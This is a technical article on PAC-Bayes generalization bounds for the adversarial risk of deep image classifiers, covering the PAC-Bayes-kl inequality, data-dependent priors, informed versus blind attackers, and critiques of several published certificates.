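# PAC-Bayes bounds on the adversarial risk of deep networks

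## Adversarial risk and the PAC-Bayes inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound on adversarial risk is an upper limit on a neural network's error rate on new examples when an opponent makes the worst small change available to each one. The bound is calculated from the same error rate on the training examples. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with a stated high probability. "Bayes" refers to probability distributions over the network's weights, which the theory uses in place of a single trained network. The first PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s and concerned unaltered inputs, but most of the mathematics also applies to adversarial risk.

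### Clean and adversarial risk

An example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label, drawn from an unknown distribution. A network with weights $w$ computes a classifier $h_w$. The 0-1 loss is 1 if $h_w(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise, and its average over the distribution is the risk $R(w)$, the probability of error on a new example. $R(w)$ cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk $\hat R(w)$, the fraction of $n$ available examples that the network gets wrong, is easy to compute, but it usually underestimates $R(w)$ if the network trained on those same examples. A generalization bound limits how much $R(w)$ can exceed $\hat R(w)$.

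Now let an adversary add a perturbation $\epsilon$ of norm at most $r$ to the input. The adversarial loss is

$$\ell_r(w; x, y) = \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} \mathbf{1}[h_w(x+\epsilon) \neq y],$$

which equals 1 as soon as a single perturbation within the radius works. Its average over new examples is the adversarial risk $R_r(w)$, also known as robust or worst-case risk, and its average over the $n$ examples is the adversarial error $\hat R_r(w)$. The difference $R_r(w) - \hat R_r(w)$ is the robust generalization gap. Since the adversary may also leave the input alone, $R_r(w)$ is never below $R(w)$.

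CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one number. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the adversary shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and its usual radius is 0.5. Within that radius, an adversary can move one colour value through half its range, or move all 3,072 by a little over two steps each. A person would still recognise a photograph of a ship after either change. On MNIST, the set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius is much larger, at 0.3.

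Computing the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes gradient steps that raise the loss and moves the perturbation back inside the radius whenever it leaves. Adversarial training trains the network on the inputs that such an attack finds. A failed attack does not prove that the network withstands perturbations the attack did not try. A pointwise certificate is a proof that a classifier gives a particular image the same label under every perturbation within the radius. One way to obtain such a certificate is randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with its most frequent answer under Gaussian input noise.

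The averaged-perturbation risk is the probability of error when the perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution rather than chosen as the worst case. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) gave the first general PAC-Bayes bounds in this area, for risks of this kind. As long as the distribution stays within the radius, the averaged-perturbation risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk, so an upper bound on it does not bound the adversarial risk.

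### A distribution over networks

The basic PAC-Bayes theorem applies to a probability distribution $Q$ over weight vectors, called the posterior, rather than to a single weight vector. The learner may choose $Q$ after seeing the data. The theorem also needs a reference distribution $P$, called the prior, which the learner must fix without using the data that enter the bound. These names are a little misleading. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* that no likelihood connects the two distributions as it would in Bayesian statistics, and that the posterior can be any distribution.

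A Gibbs classifier draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction. Its risk $R(Q)$ is the average of $R(w)$ over the posterior, and its empirical risk $\hat R(Q)$ is the same average of $\hat R(w)$. A majority vote outputs the label predicted by weights with most of the posterior mass. If the vote is wrong on some input, weights with at least half of the posterior mass must be wrong there too, so the vote's risk is at most $2R(Q)$. Viallard and colleagues extend this factor of two to perturbed inputs. The factor is pessimistic because, in practice, votes tend to err less often than the individual classifiers.

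The price of choosing $Q$ after seeing the data is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q} \ln \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

or KL term for short. It is zero when the posterior equals the prior and grows as the posterior concentrates on weights that the prior considered unlikely.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the central inequality in 2001, and Andreas Maurer later sharpened its logarithmic term. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state it in the form that most current work uses. For two error rates $q$ and $p$, write

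$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

the divergence between two biased coins. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent examples, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le c, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a weight vector $w$ fixed before seeing the data, the errors on the $n$ examples are independent coin flips, so the expected value of $\exp(n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w)))$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. The same bound holds after averaging over the prior, because the prior does not depend on the sample and the two averages can be swapped. This step would fail if the prior depended on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the prior average on the actual sample is then at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Changing from the prior average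 to an average under $Q$ adds a term of exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, for all $Q$ at once, and the convexity of kl completes the proof. The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1, not only the 0-1 loss.

The bound is useful for training because it holds for all $Q$ at once. The learner can search for the posterior with the smallest bound, for example by gradient descent, using the same examples that the bound is computed on, and the guarantee still holds for the posterior it finds.

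To get a limit on $R(Q)$ itself one inverts the divergence numerically. The inverse kl,

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q, c) = \sup\{p \in [q, 1] : \mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \le c\},$$

is the largest true error compatible with an observed error $q$ at complexity charge $c$. So $R(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}(\hat R(Q), c)$. Many papers use a looser closed form, which follows from Pinsker's inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$:

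$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{c/2}.$$

The square-root bound is looser than the inverse-kl bound, especially when the observed error is small. At $c = 0.01$ and no training errors, the inverse kl gives 1.0% and the square-root form 7.1%. With an observed error of 2%, the bounds are 4.7% and 9.1%. At 25%, a more typical level for adversarial error on CIFAR-10, they are 31.4% and 32.1%, so the choice hardly matters.

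$\hat R(Q)$ is an average over infinitely many networks, so in practice it has to be estimated by sampling. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw $m$ = 150,000 weight vectors from the posterior and measure their average error. They apply the inverse kl to this average, with $\ln(2/\delta')/m$ as the second argument, where $\delta'$ is a second failure probability. They then substitute the result into the main bound. With $\delta = 0.025$ and $\delta' = 0.01$, the final number holds with probability at least 96.5%. A risk certificate is a number computed in this way, together with its stated confidence.

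### Why noise in the weights makes certification cheaper

The logarithm in $c$ is small. With 30,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$ it adds about 0.0003, so nearly everything depends on the KL term. Almost all work on deep networks uses Gaussian distributions for both prior and posterior. If the two have means $w_P$ and $w_Q$ and the same variance $s^2$ for every weight, the KL term reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\lVert w_Q - w_P \rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

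If the variances differ, each weight contributes a further amount that depends only on the ratio of the two.

A larger $s$ makes the KL term smaller because two wide distributions overlap more than two narrow ones with the same centres. Suppose the bound uses 30,000 examples and the KL term is allowed to contribute 0.01 to $c$, which corresponds to a KL term of 300. The whole weight vector may then move about 0.24 from the prior's centre at $s = 0.01$, and about 2.4 at $s = 0.1$. In terms of information, noisy weights contain less about the training set because their exact values do not matter.

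Noise in the weights, however, damages the network. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. A good certificate therefore needs a region of weight space that is wide, close to the prior and full of networks with low error. Researchers studying "flat minima" have long asked whether gradient descent finds such regions on its own. PAC-Bayes training searches for them explicitly by including the noise and the KL term in the objective.

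### Vacuous bounds and where the prior sits

An error probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it holds for any classifier. Classical bounds are vacuous for nearly all modern networks. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, which for neural networks is typically at least the number of weights, so they require about as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that on MNIST a fully connected first layer of only 72 units makes these bounds vacuous. A non-vacuous bound can still be weak. With ten equally common classes, a certificate of 95% error is non-vacuous, even though random guessing has an error of 90%.

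PAC-Bayes bounds can be vacuous as well, usually because the prior is centred far from any good network. *Information on trajectories* (2026) demonstrates this with a network already trained on CIFAR-10. It freezes everything but the 650 weights of the last layer and computes a PAC-Bayes-type certificate on the held-out test images, where the network's error is 7.8%. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.01 centred at zero, the KL term is about 330,000 and the bound is 41.7, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Centring the same prior at the trained weights, with the classifier and data unchanged, lowers the bound to 0.153.

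Centring the prior at trained weights was legitimate there because the images in the bound had not been used in training. Data-dependent priors generalise this approach. The learner splits the data, trains a network in the ordinary way on one part, and centres the prior on the result. The posterior starts from that centre and may train on all the data, but only the examples not used to train the prior count towards $n$. Using more data for the prior gives a better centre and a smaller KL term, but leaves a smaller $n$. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) points out that the final bound depends only on the last batch of data, so the confidence in the prior gained from earlier examples is lost. To preserve it, the method splits the posterior's risk into a scaled-down copy of the prior's risk and an excess over that copy, then bounds the prior's risk in the same way, stage by stage. The textbook *Machine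 Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also presents the method as a fix for this loss.

### Certificates for clean error

Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error were 16% to 22%, while the error on held-out data was about 3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then used data-dependent priors to bring the bounds much closer to the test error. Their best bound on ten-class MNIST was 1.55%, for a Gibbs classifier with a test error of 1.04%, and their best on CIFAR-10 was 16.67%, against a test error of 14.75%.

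These certificates were tight mainly because of their priors. Without training data in the prior, the best MNIST certificate in the same experiments was 21.65%. On CIFAR-10, the prior used 70% of the training images, leaving 15,000 for the bound. The network at the prior's centre already had a test error of 14.90%, so training the posterior gained only 0.15 percentage points. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) object that on such tasks the method becomes a train-test split with added complexity, and they do not use data-dependent priors. Their certificates are about 31.5% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, the latter only for small networks of four or five layers; larger ones gave vacuous bounds. The conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez,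 Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026), describes the CIFAR-10 figures as the first bounds on 0-1 loss for that dataset that are not data-dependent. The gap between 74% and the 16.67% certified on CIFAR-10 with a data-dependent prior is a fair measure of how much modern certificates depend on their priors.

Other recent work changes which model is certified. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the network of interest unchanged, certify a simpler surrogate, and use unlabelled data to bound how often the two disagree. Göring and colleagues drop the weight distributions and certify a single deterministic network through its last hidden layer, also using unlabelled held-out inputs. Their error bounds are 2.6% on MNIST and 12.4% on CIFAR-10, the latter for a network with a test error of 4.3%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model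 Judges* (2026) computes PAC-Bayes certificates for language models that act as judges in safety oversight, and finds that a generalized form of Olivier Catoni's bound is tighter than the alternatives it tests. All these figures concern unaltered inputs, and Göring and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not certify robustness.

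## Putting the worst-case loss into the bound

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem holds for adversarial error in the same form as for clean error. To see why, fix a weight vector $w$ before looking at the data. The adversarial loss $\ell_r(w; x, y)$ contains a maximum over infinitely many perturbations, but the result is still a function of one example, with the value 0 or 1. The adversary's best perturbation of an image depends on $w$ and on that image, not on the other images in the sample. The losses of $w$ on the $n$ examples are therefore independent coin flips that come up 1 with probability $R_r(w)$, which is all that the proof for clean error required of them. Write $R_r(Q)$ and $\hat R_r(Q)$ for the averages of $R_r(w)$ and $\hat R_r(w)$ over the posterior. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

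$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_r(Q)\,\|\,R_r(Q)\big) \le c.$$

The complexity charge $c$ is the one defined for clean error. Neither the radius, nor the norm, nor the number of pixels enters it.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds carry over in the same way. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, prove one for any bounded adversarial loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a number $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, it reads

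$$R_r(Q) \le \hat R_r(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The prior may come from adversarial training, as long as the bound is computed on examples not used in that training. The user must also fix the radius in advance, but can cover 100 preselected radii simultaneously by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/100$. This adds only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the numerator of $c$, where the KL term is often in the hundreds or thousands. The argument fails for an adversary who must use the same perturbation on every image, because the best perturbation then depends on the whole sample and the losses are no longer independent.

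### What a higher training error costs

The adversary changes the empirical term. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a CIFAR-10 test error of 19% on clean images and 51% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255. Noise in the weights can raise the adversarial error further. According to *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, this increase in empirical risk is why bounds often become vacuous under attack.

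A higher empirical error raises the bound by more than the increase itself. Take $n = 30{,}000$, a KL term of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, so that $c = 0.0336$. The inverse kl then gives these bounds:

| Observed error | Upper bound on the risk | Points added | Effective variance $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.9% | 5.9 | 0.052 |
| 10% | 19.5% | 9.5 | 0.134 |
| 30% | 42.6% | 12.6 | 0.235 |
| 50% | 62.8% | 12.8 | 0.242 |

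With the sample, the KL term and the confidence all unchanged, the charge is about twice as many points at 30% as at 2%.

The cause is the variance of the loss. On a random example the 0-1 loss is a Bernoulli variable, which equals 1 with some probability $t$ and has variance $t(1-t)$. That variance is 0.02 at an error rate of 2% and 0.21 at 30%. When the true rate is small, the observed rate has little room to fluctuate, so an observation of 2% rules out a true rate of 10% quite firmly. An observation of 30% is weaker evidence against 38%. The divergence kl expresses this exactly. Its derivative in the second argument is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, and integrating from $q$ to $p$ gives

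$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{t(1-t)}\,dt = \frac{(p-q)^2}{2v},$$

where $v$ is a weighted harmonic mean of the variances $t(1-t)$ for rates between $q$ and $p$. Setting this equal to $c$ yields $p - q = \sqrt{2cv}$. Between observed errors of 2% and 30%, $v$ grows by a factor of 4.5, and the square root of 4.5 is 2.1.

The square-root bound $\sqrt{c/2}$ is the same formula with $v$ replaced by its largest possible value, 1/4. It adds 13.0 points at every error rate. Xu and Zhang's bound adds 12.9 points even with the best $\lambda$.

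For the bound to add only 5.9 points at the higher observed error of 30%, the KL term would have to fall from 1,000 to about 230, or the sample would have to grow from 30,000 to about 129,000 examples.

### An empirical term that is hard to compute

Evaluating $\hat R(w)$ takes one forward pass per example for clean error, but adversarial error requires maximising the loss over the whole perturbation ball for each example. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, which find this maximum exactly, do not scale to large networks. Averaging over the posterior multiplies the work, because each sampled weight vector has its own worst perturbation for each image. With the 150,000 weight vectors that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sampled for clean error, 30,000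 examples would require 4.5 billion maximisations.

An attack such as PGD may miss a perturbation that works, in which case its error rate is lower than the worst-case error rate. The inverse kl increases with its first argument, so the resulting bound is also too low and does not certify $R_r(Q)$. It still bounds the error rate that the same attack will cause on new examples, but a stronger attack may cause a higher one.

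Overestimating the worst-case loss, by contrast, keeps the bound valid. Suppose some computable loss $\tilde\ell$ depends on one example at a time, stays between 0 and 1 and is never smaller than $\ell_r$. The theorem then bounds the risk measured by $\tilde\ell$, and since that risk is at least $R_r(Q)$, the same bound holds for $R_r(Q)$. Mustafa and colleagues prove their main theorem this way. However, any looseness in $\tilde\ell$ increases the empirical term.

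### What the attacker sees

A Gibbs classifier draws fresh weights for every prediction, so it matters whether the attacker chooses the perturbation before or after the draw. Call an attacker informed if it sees the drawn weights, and blind if it knows the posterior but not the draw. The majority vote involves no draw at all, so anyone who knows the posterior can work out its answer to any input. This gives three risks, with every maximum over $\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le r$:

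$$R_r(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\, \max_{\epsilon}\, \mathbf{1}[h_w(x+\epsilon)\neq y] \quad \text{(informed)}$$

$$B_r(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \max_{\epsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\, \mathbf{1}[h_w(x+\epsilon)\neq y] \quad \text{(blind)}$$

$$V_r(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \max_{\epsilon}\, \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{vote}_Q(x+\epsilon)\neq y] \quad \text{(majority vote)}$$

The blind risk never exceeds the informed risk. For any example and any one perturbation, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior errs on that perturbation is at most the probability that it errs on some perturbation. This includes the perturbation a blind attacker chooses, so averaging over examples gives $B_r(Q) \le R_r(Q)$.

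The factor of two between the vote and the Gibbs classifier holds at each perturbed input separately: wherever the vote errs, so do weights with at least half the posterior mass. Taking the maximum over $\epsilon$ and then the average over examples gives

$$V_r(Q) \le 2B_r(Q) \le 2R_r(Q).$$

The vote's risk can be higher or lower than the blind risk. In a two-class problem, suppose that on every example the worst perturbation fools 60% of the posterior. The blind risk is then 60%, and the vote's risk is 100%. If the worst perturbation fools only 40%, the blind risk is 40% and the vote's risk is 0%.

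In the example with 30,000 training images, an observed error of 2% gives an upper bound of 15.9% on the vote's risk, which is still useful. With an observed error of 30%, the bound rises to 85.2%, barely better than random guessing among ten classes. The bound for the vote is vacuous once the bound on the informed risk reaches 50%.

The factor of two also requires the networks to vote on labels. Many ensembles instead average the networks' scores (logits) and choose the label with the highest average, so one network with extreme scores can override all the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that such an ensemble can be less robust than its least robust member.

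Papers use the name "adversarial risk" for different quantities. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) and Dbouk and Shanbhag use the blind risk, in which the adversary maximises the expected error. Mustafa and colleagues bound the informed risk. The informed risk suits PAC-Bayes theory because it is an average of losses that each depend on a single weight vector, as the proof requires. In the blind risk, the maximum depends on all the weight vectors at once. A bound on the informed risk also bounds the blind risk, but the converse does not hold. Viallard and colleagues use this relation for a blind attacker limited to a sampled set of perturbations, and their bound takes the worst sampled perturbation for each voter separately.

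Suppose ten equally likely networks each fail on a certain image, each at a perturbation that fools none of the other nine. An informed attacker, who knows which network will answer, always succeeds on that image, while a blind attacker has to guess the network and succeeds one time in ten. The detour therefore loses 0.9 on this image. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player tries to match the other's hidden coin.

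Dbouk and Shanbhag calculate the gap between the informed and blind risks for two networks chosen with equal probability. Let $g$ be the probability that, on a random example, an attacker can fool each network but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. The informed risk is the mean of the two networks' adversarial risks, and the blind risk is lower by $g/2$. The blind risk is lower than the better network's adversarial risk only if $g$ exceeds the difference between the two networks' risks. For $J$ networks with adversarial risks $R_1 \le \dots \le R_J$, the blind risk is at most $R_J$ and at least the smallest of the ratios $R_j/j$.

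Four networks with an adversarial risk of 51% each could, in principle, reach a blind risk of 13%. The reduction in their experiments was much smaller. A random choice among four ResNet-18s, adversarially trained from different starting points, had an error of 48.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.3% for the first of them alone. A training method designed to make $g$ large reached 47.9%. The reduction was small because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. Networks with weights drawn from a narrow Gaussian around a single centre are probably even more alike than separately trained ones, so bounding the informed risk instead of the blind risk seems to raise the bound by a few points at most.

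On clean inputs there is no maximum, so both risks equal $R(Q)$. Because $R(Q)$ is an average over networks, no posterior has a lower clean risk than the best single network in it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) finds that minimising clean risk requires no randomization. The same reasoning applies to the informed risk, so drawing weights at random can protect a classifier only while the draw stays secret.

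### Linear regression, where the maximum has a formula

For a linear model, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so the worst-case loss can be computed directly. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use this formula to derive PAC-Bayes certificates. They assume that labels follow $y = x^\top w^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$, that the inputs have mean zero and mean squared length $\rho^2$, and that the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $s^2$ for each of the $d$ weights. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which here is the squared residual divided by $2\tau^2$, plus a constant, so it has no upper limit and is not an error probability.

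A perturbation $\epsilon$ changes the prediction by $w^\top\epsilon$, which can take any value between $-r\lVert w\rVert$ and $r\lVert w\rVert$ for $\ell_2$ perturbations. The attacker therefore moves the input a distance $r$ along the direction of $w$, towards whichever side worsens the fit, and the loss becomes

$$\ell_r(w;x,y) = \frac{\big(|y - x^\top w| + r\lVert w\rVert\big)^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\tau^2).$$

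For logistic, Poisson and related regressions, the maximum also lies at one of the two endpoints, so evaluating both is enough to find it. The certificates cover only the Gaussian case.

The robust posterior puts this loss in the place of the ordinary one in Bayes' rule:

$$Q_r(w) \propto P(w)\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_r(w;x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

The Gibbs posterior minimises the expected total adversarial loss plus the KL term among all distributions. At $r=0$ it is Gaussian. For positive $r$, the product of the residual and $\lVert w\rVert$ makes it non-Gaussian, and Sabanayagam and colleagues sample from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to guide the sampling.

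Since the loss is unbounded, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem does not apply. The certificates rest instead on a theorem for losses whose tails are light enough under the prior, which here means that $\kappa = 2s^2(\rho^2+r^2)/\tau^2$ must be below 1. Write $L_r(w)$ for the expected adversarial loss on a new example and $\hat L_r(w)$ for its average on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

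$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L_r(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat L_r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{1 + \kappa(d-1) + \rho^2\lVert w^*\rVert^2/\tau^2}{1-\kappa}.$$

The last term is the weak point because it does not shrink as $n$ grows and it contains the length of the true weight vector, which is known only in simulations. The synthetic experiments use $d=5$, $\tau^2 = 1/9$, $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\lVert w^*\rVert^2 = 0.5$. With these values and with $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, the term is 7.6 for every $n$. Measured adversarial losses on real datasets in the same paper are between about 1.0 and 1.3.

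For the robust posterior, the paper replaces the empirical loss and the KL term with an explicit formula in the data. That formula appears to contain an algebra error, because it divides the term for the fit to the labels by $k_r = 1 + 2nr^2s^2/\tau^2$, while the preceding step requires multiplying by $k_r$. At $n = 10{,}000$ and the values above, $k_r$ is 19, so the printed term is too small by a factor of 361. The general inequality does not depend on this step.

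The paper also bounds the adversarial loss of the ordinary Bayesian posterior. This bound doubles the data-dependent terms and adds a penalty of $d r^2 s^2/(\tau^2 - 2nr^2s^2)$, which is valid only when $2nr^2s^2 < \tau^2$. At the same values, this condition fails beyond 555 examples, so the bound gives no guarantee for larger datasets.

With $r = 0.1$ and a prior variance of $1/d$, the robust posterior had a lower adversarial loss than the ordinary posterior on each of seven real regression datasets. The largest difference was on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, where the robust posterior's loss was 1.218 and the ordinary posterior's was 1.254. On Air Foil, a dataset of aerodynamic noise measurements, the two differed by 0.002, well within the variation between runs. The ordinary posterior had the lower clean loss on five of the seven datasets. Sabanayagam and colleagues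 describe the robust posterior as consistently more robust, but with a prior variance of 1/100 the ordinary posterior had a slightly lower adversarial loss on two datasets, again by less than the variation between runs.

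## Averaged-perturbation risk and its distance from the worst case

For most classifiers, unlike linear ones, the worst perturbation has no formula. Viallard and colleagues replace the search for it with random draws. For each example $(x,y)$ they fix a probability distribution $\omega$ over the perturbations of norm at most $r$, which may differ from one example to the next. Their classifier is a majority vote on a two-class problem. Let

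$$a(x,y) = \Pr_{\epsilon\sim\omega}\big[\mathrm{vote}_Q(x+\epsilon)\neq y\big]$$

be the share of perturbations, weighted by $\omega$, that fool the vote on one example. The averaged-perturbation risk of the vote is the mean of this share over new examples, $V_\omega(Q) = \mathbb{E}[a(x,y)]$.

An image that only one perturbation in a million can flip adds a millionth of an error to this risk, yet it counts as a full error in the adversarial risk. To get closer to the worst case, Viallard and colleagues also define an averaged-max risk. It takes $k$ independent perturbations of each example and counts an error if at least one of them fools the vote. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-a)^k$, so

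$$V_{\omega,k}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-a(x,y))^k\big].$$

For any $k' \le k$, the relaxed risks and the vote's adversarial risk $V_r(Q)$ satisfy

$$V_\omega(Q) \le V_{\omega,k'}(Q) \le V_{\omega,k}(Q) \le V_r(Q).$$

We first check this on a single example. The quantity $1-(1-a)^k$ equals $a$ at $k=1$ and never falls as $k$ grows, which gives the first two inequalities. It is at most 1 and is positive only if $a>0$, in which case some perturbation within the radius fools the vote and the adversarial loss is 1. Averaging over examples completes the proof.

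The averaged-max risk can approach its limit very slowly as the number of draws grows. If one perturbation in a million fools the vote on some image, 100 draws have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one, and it takes about 690,000 draws to reach a 50% chance. The limit is the probability that $a>0$, which can still be smaller than $V_r(Q)$ because the set of perturbations that fool the vote may have probability zero under $\omega$.

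### An inequality in the other direction

To get from the averaged risk to the adversarial risk, Viallard and colleagues use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $\Delta$ be the distribution of a randomly perturbed example $(x+\epsilon, y)$, and $\Pi$ that of the example after the worst perturbation. The event "the vote errs" has probability $V_\omega(Q)$ under $\Delta$ and $V_r(Q)$ under $\Pi$, so

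$$V_r(Q) \le V_\omega(Q) + \mathrm{TV}(\Pi, \Delta).$$

Suppose that the data consist of finitely many images and that the noise has a continuous density, such as uniform noise in a ball. The worst perturbation moves each image to one particular point, so $\Pi$ puts all its probability on a finite set, which continuous noise hits with probability zero. The distance is therefore 1, and the inequality reduces to $V_r(Q) \le V_\omega(Q) + 1$, which is true of any two risks. Evaluating the distance on a dataset instead of the unknown data distribution gives the same trivial bound.

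The paper's formula for the distance is the average over $\Delta$ of $\frac12|\Pi/\Delta - 1|$, which is correct only if $\Delta$ gives positive probability to every event that $\Pi$ does. In the finite example, the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1, because the points with positive probability under $\Pi$ have zero probability under $\Delta$ and so don't contribute to the average. With a distance of 1/2, the inequality would be false for any vote with an adversarial risk of 100% and an averaged-perturbation risk near zero.

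The distance can be smaller when the images vary more widely than the perturbations do. For example, a linear classifier might be applied to two classes, each with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions and a standard deviation of $r$ in every direction. The worst perturbation shifts each distribution by $r$ towards the decision boundary, while random noise of length $r$ barely changes it. The distance is then about 0.38, so the adversarial risk exceeds the averaged-perturbation risk by at most 38 percentage points. But computing this number requires knowing both the data distribution and the worst perturbations, which the random draws were meant to avoid computing.

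### Why more perturbations do not tighten the bound

Both PAC-Bayes bounds in the paper apply to the Gibbs classifier and carry over to the vote through the factor of two. Each voter $h$ outputs a score between −1 and 1, whose sign is its predicted label. Its loss on a perturbed example is $\frac12(1 - y\,h(x+\epsilon))$, which runs from 0 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident wrong one. If voters output only −1 or 1, this is the 0-1 loss. Write $G_\omega(Q)$ for the average loss over the posterior, new examples and perturbations, and $\hat G_\omega(Q)$ for the average over the $nk$ perturbed training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

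$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat G_\omega(Q)\,\|\,G_\omega(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The right-hand side contains $n$, the number of images, but not $k$, the number of perturbations per image. With 5,000 images and 100 perturbations of each, the sample has 500,000 members, but $n$ is still 5,000.

Perturbed copies of one image are not independent, so Viallard and colleagues use a theorem for dependent samples from *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009). The theorem relies on a graph, which here has a point for every perturbed example and joins two points if they come from the same image. Colouring the points so that no joined pair shares a colour splits the sample into groups of independent examples. The $k$ copies of an image are all joined, so they need $k$ colours. No more are needed, because the first copy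 of every image can get one colour, the second copy another, and so on. The theorem divides the sample size by the number of colours, which leaves $nk/k = n$, the number of images.

A shorter argument gives almost the same result. The average loss of a fixed voter over the $k$ copies of an image lies between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent across images. The ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl theorem therefore applies to them, with $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ in place of $\ln((n+1)/\delta)$. Increasing $k$ gives a less variable estimate of how each image responds to noise, but it provides no information about images outside the sample.

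### A charge for voters with different weak points

The averaged-max risk needs a different treatment because of the maximum over the $k$ perturbations. Write $G_{\omega,k}(Q)$ for its Gibbs counterpart, in which all voters face the same worst draw. This is a blind risk, so Viallard and colleagues bound it through the informed one, in which each voter faces its own worst draw. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

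$$G_{\omega,k}(Q) \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\max_{j\le k}\frac{1-y_i h(x_i+\epsilon_{ij})}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

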